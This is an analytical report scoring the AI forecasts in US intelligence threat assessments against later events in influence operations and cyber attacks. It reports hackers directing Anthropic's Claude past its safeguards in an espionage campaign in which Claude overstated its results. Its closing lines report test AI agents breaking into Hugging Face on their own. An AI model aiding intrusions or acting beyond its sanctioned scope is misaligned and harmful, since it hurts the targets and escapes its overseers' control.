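# AI forecasts in the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessments, 2023–2025

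## What the assessments said about AI and how to check it

The Annual Threat Assessment is an unclassified report on threats to the United States that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sends to Congress every year. ODNI coordinates the US intelligence agencies, known together as the intelligence community, and the report states their joint view. Artificial intelligence (AI) took up a few sentences in the 2023 edition and had its own heading by March 2026. In between, ODNI's analysts made a series of statements about how AI would help foreign propagandists, hackers, weapon makers and the Chinese state. As of December 2026, enough has happened to check many of them.

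The wording of the assessments makes their AI forecasts hard to check. The analysts sometimes named an actor, an act and a probability, but they often wrote only that something "may" or "could" happen, which no event can prove wrong. Before judging whether ODNI was right, a reader has to establish what it claimed, how sure it was, and by when the event should have happened.

### Who writes the reports, and for what period

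Congress ordered the report in Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's body of senior analysts, prepares it with the agencies. When Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the 2025 edition to the Senate's intelligence committee, she called it the "collective assessment of the 18 U.S. intelligence elements" (Gabbard, 2025, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*). Readers therefore cannot attribute a weak sentence to one agency's drafting.

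The public text contains only part of what the agencies know. ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so a vague public sentence may have a precise classified version that outsiders can't judge.

The Annual Threat Assessments from 2023 to 2026 all state in their introductions that they focus on the most direct and serious threats "during the next year". A forecast without its own date therefore has a default deadline of twelve months. The editions from 2024 on add "primarily" before those words, which loosens the deadline a little, and some forecasts run for "the next several years" or to 2030.

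Two dates matter for each edition: the information cut-off, which is the last day whose news the analysts could use, and the release date, when the public could first read the assessment. The 2024 edition had a cut-off of 22 January and was published seven weeks later, on 11 March, according to IC News' *ODNI releases 2024 IC threat assessment* (2024). The gap had shrunk to four days by the 2026 edition, based on the release date in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

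| Edition | Information cut-off | Public release | Where AI sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | Short general section, "Developments in Technology"; one line under China |
| 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | General section, "Disruptive Technology"; passages under China and Russia |
| 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | Under China and Russia; no general technology section |
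| 2026 | 14 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Its own heading, "AI", under "Technological Challenges" |

### From one line to a heading

The cut-off for the 2023 edition came seven weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) to a mass audience. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) does not contain the term "generative AI" or the word "deepfake", which refers to AI-made or AI-altered recordings and pictures of things that never happened.

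The assessment discussed AI in general terms. It said new technologies, especially AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms for them. Converging technologies were "likely to create potentially breakthrough technologies", which "could lead to" new threats. That sentence contains three hedges, and only "likely" has an official meaning. One line in the China chapter said the country was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis, "which could expand beyond domestic use".

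In a separate passage on digital repression and influence, however, the 2023 edition forecast that foreign states' malicious use of digital technology would become more "pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years. It did not name a tool for this automation. According to the foreword, the report was not exhaustive, so the omission of a topic is not a forecast that nothing would happen.

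ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) said far more about AI than the 2023 edition. It described AI as entering "its industrial age", with possible consequences ranging from "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to shape what a foreign public believes or does. It also reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems. It judged that governments in general were "likely to exploit" intrusive new technologies, including generative AI, to repress critics living abroad. This judgment is one of the few on AI in the 2024 edition with a proper likelihood term, and it covers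 "the next several years", a period that has not yet ended.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) was reorganized "by actor or perpetrator", with drug traffickers and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The new structure dropped the general technology section, which had contained the 2024 warnings about viruses and chemical weapons, and the chapter on criminals and terrorists does not mention AI. But the passages on states became more specific. The analysts judged that the PLA "probably plans to use" large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate personas. They reported that Russia was making "highly-capable deepfakes", and were almost certain that China had a strategy to overtake the United States in AI influence by 2030.

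The gain in precision did not last. The AI section of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), about a page long, contains no official likelihood term. The analysts call China "the most capable competitor" and state its 2030 aim without "almost certainly". They describe AI as "a defining technology for the 21st century", note that militaries have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting, and add that humans must keep control of the machines. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the edition also "skips disinformation", the danger that had brought generative AI into the 2024 report.

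### What "probably" means

Intelligence analysts call words of this kind estimative language. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires an analyst who expresses a likelihood to use one of seven terms or a listed synonym. Each term stands for a range of probabilities. The midpoints in the last column are calculated from those ranges and are not part of the directive.

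| Term | Synonym | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | Probable, probably | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain(ly) | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

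Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 assessment reprints this table, so a reader unfamiliar with the directive could take "probably" to mean barely more likely than not or almost certain. Either reading would miss part of the intended range.

"May" and "could" are not in the table, for good reason. Every term in the table rules out some probabilities; "unlikely," for example, rules out a 70% chance. "May" rules out only impossibility, so it is compatible with both 5% and 95%. If the event happens, the agency can point to its warning, and if it doesn't, the agency never said it would. "May" is defensible as an honest sign that the analysts had no basis for a number, but under ICD 203 they should then explain where the uncertainty comes from, and a one-line bullet point in a public report seldom has room for that.

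A judgment can also lose its probability term between editions. In 2023 ODNI wrote that if Beijing feared an imminent major conflict with the United States, it "almost certainly would consider" aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure. ODNI changed this to "would consider" in 2024 and "could consider" in 2025. The analysts may have grown less sure, or an editor may have trimmed the sentence. Under the directive, analysts should state how a major judgment has changed since earlier reports, but they did not do so in these passages.

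### A procedure for checking a sentence

Under ODNI's standard on accuracy, analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, because "clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy". Readers outside the intelligence community can apply that standard with the following steps.

1. Copy the exact words, verb included. "Will attempt to influence" is a much easier claim to satisfy than "will influence".
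2. Find the likelihood term and its ICD 203 range. If there is none, record that there is none. A bare "will" can turn out true or false, but the directive attaches no number to it.
3. Fix the horizon. Use the date in the sentence if it has one, and otherwise one year from release, which is slightly more generous than one year from the cut-off.
4. Write a resolution criterion, that is, a stated test with a date that decides whether the forecast came true. It should name the evidence that counts, such as an indictment or an official attribution.
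5. Ask whether the thing was already public at the information cut-off. If it was, the sentence is a report of the news, however accurate.
6. Rule the sentence true, false or not scorable.

A checker can bias the result without noticing in the fourth step, writing the criterion. Ideally, someone writes it before the outcome is known. Anyone who writes it in late 2026 already knows a good deal about what happened, and will be tempted to read a sentence too broadly or too narrowly to get a particular result. The best protection is to keep to the nouns and verbs the analysts chose.

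A sentence can be "not scorable" because it lacks a probability, a date, or an outcome that outsiders can observe. The 2025 judgment about the PLA's plans for language models includes a probability ("probably," which means 55–80%), but it concerns a foreign military's intention, which outsiders can't observe. Public evidence of fake personas would show that somebody was using them, but not that the PLA planned to, and a lack of such evidence wouldn't rule out a plan.

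### One example, worked through

In the Russia chapter of the 2024 edition, ODNI wrote that Moscow "probably will attempt to affect the elections" in the United States that year. "Probably" means a range of 55–80%, with a midpoint of 67.5%. The forecast could fairly be counted as correct if, by election day on 5 November 2024, Russian state bodies or people acting for them had covertly tried to sway American voters, and US authorities had attributed the effort to them with published evidence.

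The usual measure for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

At the midpoint, the Russian forecast scores (0.675 − 1)² = 0.106 if true and (0.675 − 0)² = 0.456 if false. Russia did make the attempt, so the score is 0.106. That score depends on using the midpoint: if the analysts meant 80%, it would be 0.04, and if they meant 55%, it would be 0.2025.

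This result is respectable but not impressive. In the same passage, the analysts noted that Moscow had run influence operations against US elections for decades, most recently in the 2022 midterms. Someone who assumed that Russia would do it again would have given a higher probability and scored better. Even if exactly 67.5% of the events analysts call probable happen, their average score will be about 0.219, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. One correct forecast using "probably" therefore tells us very little about skill. Scores for "almost certainly" vary more. At its midpoint, it scores 0.001 when the event happens and 0.941 when it does not.

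In the next sentence, the analysts wrote that Russia's influence actors "may use new technologies, such as generative AI", to improve their capabilities and their reach into Western audiences. The sentence has a subject, an act and, by default, a deadline, but no probability. If Russia did use generative AI, reading "may" as 5% gives a score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible, while reading it as 95% gives 0.0025. We can record that the event happened, but we can't give ODNI a score for the forecast, because the score would depend on the reader's guess at the probability.

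The "may" is also odd because the technology section, fourteen pages later, states without hedging that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and is working on the ability to fool experts. The two sentences do not contradict each other, since the earlier one concerns Western audiences and the later one singles out war zones and unstable countries as targets. But the analysts evidently knew that Russia already had the tool, and they could have written "likely" instead of "may".

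### Is a warning a forecast?

A serious objection to all of this scoring is that the reports are threat assessments, and a warning serves a different purpose from a forecast. If ODNI warns of an attack, and the warning leads someone to harden the target, the attack may never come. Scoring would then count a successful warning as an error. ODNI's own introduction supports this reading, since it describes a near-term focus that "may help head off greater threats in the future". A missed attack also usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a sensible agency will warn of dangers that it considers improbable.

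When a predicted event does not occur, a checker should look for a documented countermeasure, such as a network taken down, a plot exposed or a defence installed in time, before ruling the forecast a miss. Without such evidence, the checker should not credit prevention, because the same explanation could excuse any failed prediction.

The objection does not excuse vague wording. An agency that wants to raise an improbable danger can call it "very unlikely" and explain why it would be grave, which gives a policymaker more information than "could" does. An agency that expects its warning to change the outcome can make the forecast conditional. ODNI's analysts did this in their 2023 sentence about Beijing and cyber operations, which has a condition, an act and an official likelihood term. A number would not weaken the alarm either. People deciding how much to spend on a defence need to know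 whether the probability of the danger is 5% or 60%, especially when the warning is meant to make them act.

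## Influence operations and elections

The 2024 US presidential election is the best test of what ODNI wrote about AI and influence, because ODNI published a series of updates on foreign activity during the last hundred days of the campaign. Together with reports from prosecutors and technology companies, the updates show fairly clearly whether foreign operators used AI. They contain much less evidence on whether the material reached many people, and almost none on whether it changed beliefs or votes. Most of ODNI's forecasts were about use, so a forecast can be correct even if the material's reach and effect are unknown.

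### The claims, year by year

The 2023 edition was the first with a section on digital authoritarianism and malign influence, as Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines pointed out three weeks after its release (Haines, 2023, *DNI Haines, Summit for Democracy, Opening Remarks*). Its main forecast was that foreign states' malicious use of digital technology "will become more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex during the next few years". The analysts named no tool and used no likelihood term for this forecast, though later in the same sentence they judged that such use "probably will outpace efforts to protect digital freedoms". They also wrote that governments were "likely" to learn quickly how to use intrusive technologies against their critics, especially automated surveillance and techniques for identifying people.

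A year later, ODNI's 2024 assessment named a specific tool, saying that China was "experimenting with generative AI" in its influence work and "may attempt to influence the U.S. elections in 2024 at some level". It added that even if Beijing set limits, people it did not directly supervise might act on their own. These forecasts are broad enough to cover nearly anything a Chinese propagandist could have done that year, with or without orders.

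The 2024 assessment said that Russian influence actors "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences and that Russia was "developing the capability to fool experts" with deepfakes. Like the 2023 assessment, it said governments would "likely" exploit technology for repression abroad, and it added generative AI to the technologies they would use. It also warned that Iran might target the election by combining hacking and propaganda, but did not mention AI in that passage.

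ODNI (2025) judged that Beijing was "likely to feel emboldened" to increase its influence work over the following years, especially once AI made that work more effective and harder to detect. It also judged that the PLA "probably" planned to use language models for fake news and false personas. Its forecast that Russia's influence activities "will almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume" uses the strongest likelihood term of the three, but ODNI did not tie that forecast to AI.

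### What foreign operators did with AI in 2024

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia had made more AI content about the election than either China or Iran, in text, images, audio and video. Some of it showed or discussed prominent Americans. The content was consistent with Moscow's wider effort to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Iranian operators used AI to write social media posts and articles for websites that posed as news outlets, in English and Spanish. In the 2024 assessment, ODNI's analysts had predicted the Iranian effort but not its use of AI.

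ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) judged that China "probably does not plan" to influence the outcome of the presidential race. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) dropped the "probably" and said that China was not seeking to do so. China was, however, trying to influence congressional races in which it saw a candidate as a threat to its core interests, especially on Taiwan. Pro-China accounts also used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the mid-September update said that China was not using AI for any specific operation aimed at election outcomes.

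Six months later, the 2025 assessment repeated the passage about news anchors almost word for word. Under the procedure for checking a sentence, the repeated passage counts as a report of information that had already been reported.

Relying on these updates to check the forecasts is risky because ODNI issued both. Other bodies documented some of the same activity. On 9 July 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, whose operators had used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes how OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that were being used to produce articles and comments about the US election. The report supports ODNI's account of Iran and draws on OpenAI's own view of the evidence.

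The most detailed case came after the vote, when the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it tied to Russian military intelligence, on 31 December 2024. The Treasury said the centre ran a network of at least 100 websites, had built its own server for generative AI tools to avoid relying on foreign hosting companies that might block it, and had manipulated a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) had already attributed fabricated claims about the Democratic vice-presidential candidate to Russian actors.

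The late October update also contains a forecast with a likelihood term and a horizon of about two weeks, and the annual reports contain few like it. The analysts expected foreign influence efforts to intensify before election day, especially through social media posts, some of which were "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". The forecast was too cautious, since the same office had reported a month earlier that Russia and Iran were already making such posts.

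### How good the fakes were

The claim about fooling experts fared worst during the campaign. At a briefing in September 2024, an ODNI official told reporters that foreign AI content was "not as believable as you might expect" and that various tools could often identify it (CyberScoop, *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses*, 2024). The official named three things that foreign actors would have to do before AI became a larger risk: get round the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the output well. They were behind in all three. The Moscow centre's private server looks like an attempt at the first, but it did nothing to help with distribution.

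Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) quotes the same official calling AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". AI sped up translation and let operators produce more material, tailored to more audiences. Some of the best-known Russian efforts of that autumn needed no AI. In one, Russian operators used paid actors to stage a video in which a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. In another case, the Justice Department accused the state broadcaster RT of channelling nearly $10 million to American influencers, who said they did not know where the money came from.

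None of this strictly refutes the 2024 sentence, because a state can be "developing" a capability for years without acquiring it. It is harder to explain why ODNI described Russia's deepfakes as "highly-capable" in March 2025, six months after the briefing. Its analysts may have seen better deepfakes in the meantime, or had examples from Ukraine in mind, but they cited no evidence for the stronger wording.

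### Reach

At the September briefing, intelligence officials declined to discuss the scope or impact of the foreign campaigns. They said that doing so would partly require monitoring social media activity that the First Amendment protects. ODNI's updates therefore could not have shown how many Americans saw the material. The mid-September update says only that the degree to which Russia's AI content had been released and spread "varies".

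Most of the social media posts in OpenAI's Iranian case received few or no likes, shares or comments. In October 2024, OpenAI said in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations so far that year and had seen no sign that its models had helped them build viral audiences. Meta said in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year.

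These figures support the same conclusion, but both companies had an interest in the result, and neither could count what it had failed to detect. Meta's percentage is also based on the number of fact-checked items, so one deepfake that millions of people watched would barely change it.

A viral Russian clip purported to show somebody destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls it a deepfake, but federal agencies said at the time that Russian actors had "manufactured" it, which leaves open whether they used AI. The clip shows that Russian content could reach a large audience, but it is weak evidence that AI helped it to do so.

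The broadest study of the question is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of political AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each one, they asked whether its makers meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases, which included campaigns using AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive cases, they judged that conventional editing or an impersonator could usually have produced similar content at modest cost.

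Journalists collected the study's cases, so the sample leans towards fakes that somebody noticed and leaves out most of what circulated in private messages. Judging intent also takes some guesswork. Cost per item may be the wrong measure for an influence operation, whose operators can gain from making ten thousand mediocre posts instead of a hundred. Still, the study undercuts the 2024 assessment's phrase "rampant deepfakes", at least for that year's elections.

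### Effect

James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) that whether a foreign campaign has ever swayed an election is "notoriously difficult to determine", because too many things influence a voter's decision for anyone to isolate one of them. He notes that US government investigations have for this reason concentrated on how common the operations are and how they work. A critic who says that AI propaganda changed nothing in 2024 therefore has no better measurement of its effect than an official who says that it threatened democracy.

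US intelligence officials completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025. Citing sources familiar with it, Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that the agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had "successfully interfered". Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant, and China targeted specific races.

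ODNI uses "election interference" to mean an attack on the running of an election, such as voting or counting. It had already said in its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) that it had seen no foreign actor attempt one. If the sources used "interference" in that sense, the assessment does not show whether the propaganda affected voters. A public version of the assessment should have appeared in 2025 but was still missing in late September 2026.

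### After the election

The best-known evidence on China since then concerns the company GoLaxy. According to documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the firm built synthetic personas that could mimic real people and adapt their messages to an audience, using tools including a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It allegedly deployed personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's national security law. It also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

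Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. If the documents are genuine, they describe almost exactly the use of AI that ODNI expected of Beijing. DeepSeek released its reasoning model a year after the Taiwanese vote, so any personas used in that election must have run on something else. A profile of a congressman is evidence of preparation, but it does not establish that anyone sent messages to him or his voters. ODNI's July 2024 update mentions Chinese government bodies working with an unnamed "China-based technology company" to produce influence content more efficiently.

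GoLaxy is also not the PLA, and the evidence on the PLA itself mainly concerns intelligence work. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for this purpose. That shows the PLA is comfortable with the technology, but sorting intelligence is a different task from inventing news. A Pentagon report quoted by Biometric Update traces the PLA's interest in deception to 2011, when researchers at a Chinese military university proposed imitating the voices of foreign leaders to mislead adversaries. ODNI's "probably" therefore went modestly beyond what the US government had already published.

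The clearest public evidence of AI use in repression abroad comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The company banned accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that had used ChatGPT to help build and market a tool for monitoring social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to the Chinese authorities. Other accounts generated comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident living in the United States. AI was clearly used against critics abroad, but the evidence of how far a government directed this use comes largely from the users' own claims.

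In December 2025, Germany's foreign ministry officially blamed Russia for a campaign around the February 2025 federal election that had spread deepfakes, fake news sites and invented witnesses. It named the same Moscow centre that the US Treasury had sanctioned. The ministry's finding does not address whether the campaign influenced German voters.

### A thinner public record

On 20 August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that ODNI would cut back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had led the work on foreign threats in 2024. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation called the centre redundant, because other units already tracked foreign efforts to influence Americans, and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech. ODNI would move the centre's core functions to the National Intelligence Council and another internal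 directorate, and save at least $7 million a year.

Just Security's commentary rejects the charge of censorship, arguing that the centre told the public what foreign states were doing but never recommended removing a source or told citizens what to believe. By law, ODNI cannot formally close the centre until 2028, but Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, told Newsday that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name".

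The change matters for anyone trying to check a forecast. In 2024, ODNI and other agencies issued public statements, sometimes more than once a week. Matishak reports that officials planned two more classified reports and no further public warnings before the November 2026 midterms. Congress may have fared better than the public, as senior Democrats on the intelligence committees reported improved access under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

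State and local officials complained instead about the channels for warning them of foreign threats, which were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote", according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). US intelligence was still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but cuts to federal programmes had made it harder to pass the information on.

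The available information about the midterms fits the direction of the earlier forecasts. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both senior Democrats, described Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts. Officials told congressional staff that cheap AI tools had brought in a wider range of actors, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise reports that AI had lowered the cost of producing and spreading deceptive messages. Nobody has published figures on how many people these operations reached.

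The journalism site Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that American campaigns had also used the technology, spending heavily on AI-made ads for the midterms. ODNI's remit is foreign threats, so it was not wrong to leave this out. But a synthetic video that a voter saw in autumn 2026 may well have been a domestic campaign ad, which makes any separate foreign effect even harder to find.

### Verdicts

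| Claim | Likelihood term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: malicious digital activity will become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" | None ("will") | True on automation, plausible on the rest; no score |
| 2024: China is "experimenting with generative AI" | None | Accurate, but a report of the present |
| 2024: China "may attempt" to influence the elections | None | It did, in congressional races; not scorable |
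| 2024: Russia "may use" generative AI on Western audiences | None | It did; not scorable |
| 2024: Russia is developing deepfakes able "to fool experts" | None | Not scorable; no public sign of success by election day |
| 2024: governments will use generative AI for repression abroad | "Likely" (55–80%) | On course to be true; period still open |
| 2025: Beijing will "feel emboldened" as it fields AI | "Likely" (55–80%) | Not scorable |
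| 2025: the PLA plans to use language models for fake news and personas | "Probably" (55–80%) | Not scorable; indirect support only |
| 2025: Russian influence work will grow in sophistication and volume | "Almost certainly" (95–99%) | Not scorable without a published baseline |

The repression forecast is the hardest to judge. On a loose reading, it was bound to come true, because the analysts referred broadly to "new and more intrusive technologies" and counted at least 74 countries that had bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. A stricter criterion would require published evidence that at least two governments had used generative AI against critics abroad. The Chinese cases partly meet this criterion for one government. If evidence emerges for a second, the forecast will score 0.106 at its midpoint, the same as the forecast about Russia and the 2024 election.

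The likelihood term in the "emboldened" judgment did not make it checkable, because the analysts attached the term to a feeling. Outsiders could have checked the judgment if the analysts had written that Beijing was likely to run more covert operations against American audiences in 2025 than in 2024, and had published a count for 2024. The Russian forecast also lacked a starting figure for volume, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

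## Cyber attacks and chemical weapons

The Annual Threat Assessments discuss foreign hacking at length but almost never connect it with AI. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions each have passages on the cyber operations of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and none of these twelve passages mentions AI. The passages on ransomware gangs do not mention it either. The few claims about AI and cyber attacks, and the only one about AI and chemical weapons, are mostly in the technology sections, where the wording is looser.

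### What the analysts claimed

In 2023, ODNI wrote that adversaries were focused on acquiring and analysing data that "can make their espionage, influence, kinetic and cyber attack operations more effective". The sentence does not mention AI, though the same section refers to machine learning. Spies have always learned more from stolen data by analysing it, so no event could contradict the statement.

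A year later, ODNI listed some possible "unintended consequences" of progress in AI, including "the development of AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons". In a separate passage on China's intelligence services, it wrote that the country was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis "for intelligence operations".

The 2025 edition dropped the clause on viruses and chemical weapons and added one new claim, that the PLA "probably plans to use" language models to "enable attack networks", as well as for the fake news and false personas discussed under influence operations. ODNI did not explain what it meant by "attack networks". The other uses listed in the same sentence are all forms of deception, so the phrase could equally refer to networks of fake accounts or to tools for breaking into computers.

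### A test for the 2024 clause

The 2024 assessment mentions computer viruses and chemical weapons only as examples in a list, in a sentence about AI entering its industrial age. That left the analysts no natural place to write "likely" or "by 2026". They also named no actor, and the word "unintended" suggests that they were thinking of the people who develop AI rather than a foreign state with a plan. Two pages later, the assessment warns that the use of chemical weapons "could increase in the near future", but it does not mention AI there.

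The two halves of the clause need separate tests, because either can come true without the other. The default deadline is 11 March 2025, one year after release.

- **Viruses:** a court, a government or a security company has published evidence that an AI model wrote working code for a malicious program. Strictly, a virus is a program that copies itself, but most readers would take the word to mean any malicious software, or malware.
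- **Chemical weapons:** a government or international inspectors have documented a toxic agent that an AI system designed and that somebody then made. A molecule on a screen is not a weapon.

The first half of the forecast was correct. In October 2024, according to Japanese press reports, a Tokyo court convicted a man of creating a computer virus with generative AI. But this was hardly a forecast, because such misuse had been public for a year when the analysts warned of it. In January 2023, the security company Check Point reported that members of hacking forums were sharing malicious tools they had made with ChatGPT.

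### Two campaigns without AI

The 2025 edition names two Chinese hacking campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, hackers gained access to US critical infrastructure so that China could attack it during a crisis or war. In Salt Typhoon, hackers compromised US telecommunications networks.

The main public accounts of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon describe no role for AI. In February 2024, US agencies said that the Volt Typhoon hackers had kept their access to some victims for at least five years, so the first break-ins came well before ChatGPT. In August 2025, US and allied agencies traced activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon back to at least 2021 and said the hackers had exploited weaknesses that were already public. AI may have helped the hackers later, but the agencies did not report that it did.

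ODNI's assessments did rather well on this kind of hacking. The 2023 assessment judged that China was "almost certainly" capable of cyber attacks that could disrupt American pipelines and rail systems. The 2024 assessment said that Chinese operations "probably were intended" to prepare for attacks on infrastructure in Guam. Both judgments include an actor, a target and an official likelihood term, and none of the claims about AI and hacking includes all three.

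The analysts' omission of AI is easier to excuse in the 2024 edition than in the 2025 edition. On 14 February 2024, three weeks after the cut-off for that year's edition, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers tied to all four states had used language models, mainly for research, translation and help with code. Microsoft had not seen a significant attack that relied on them. ODNI had thirteen months to consider this evidence before the 2025 cut-off, but the cyber passages of that edition don't mention it.

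### Malware that consults a language model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that targeted Ukrainian government bodies and obtained instructions from a language model while running. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group also attributed the malware to APT28 and said it was the first the group had seen query a language model in live operations. The model was Chinese and open-weight, meaning its developer had published its trained parameters and anyone could run it.

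The model supplied instructions to an existing program, so this isn't quite the "AI-generated" virus of the 2024 clause. Neither report showed that the malware did more damage than it would have with instructions written in advance. The case matters more as evidence that a state's hackers had tried the technique on real targets.

ODNI had made no forecast about Russian hackers' use of AI, so the case could not be used to confirm one. The closest statement is a 2025 judgment that Moscow's use of AI in military operations "probably will further hone Russian tactics" in any future conflict with the United States or NATO. That judgment includes a likelihood term, but it depends on a war that has not happened.

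### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger role for AI. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

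The company estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of activity. The figure covers only tactical work and excludes the effort of building the system that ran the campaign. Claude slowed the hackers by overstating its findings, reporting login details that did not work, and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

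Outside researchers had doubts about the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same group. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it argued in the same report that Claude's abilities were "crucial for cyber defense". But a company gains little from inventing a case in which hackers got past its own safeguards. The doubts are stronger about how independently the AI worked than about whether the campaign took place.

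If Anthropic's account is right, it fits the 2024 sentence about China's AI "for intelligence operations" better than it fits anything ODNI wrote about cyber attacks. It gives only weak support to the claim about the PLA, because Anthropic did not say which part of the Chinese state was behind the group, and China's civilian intelligence service also runs hacking operations.

### What ODNI made of it in 2026

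The cyber section of the 2026 edition, published four months after Anthropic's report, does not mention AI. The AI section says only that the technology has "the potential to" influence offensive and defensive cyber operations.

On the day the 2026 assessment was released, however, Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that AI innovation "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain". "Likely" is an official likelihood term, and the written assessment uses no such term in its statements about AI and hacking. Her example was an August 2025 extortion operation in which hackers used an AI tool against government, health care and emergency services and religious institutions. She did not mention the Chinese campaign, in which people were much less involved, according to Anthropic.

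The most destructive recent attack in the 2026 edition involved no reported use of AI. On 11 March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran said it had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data, in retaliation for US attacks on Iran. ODNI did not endorse the group's figures. The case suggests that serious state-linked attacks can still happen without AI.

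### An attack without an adversary

Where the 2023–2025 editions mention AI in cyber operations at all, they treat it as a tool that someone uses. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direction from any foreign state.

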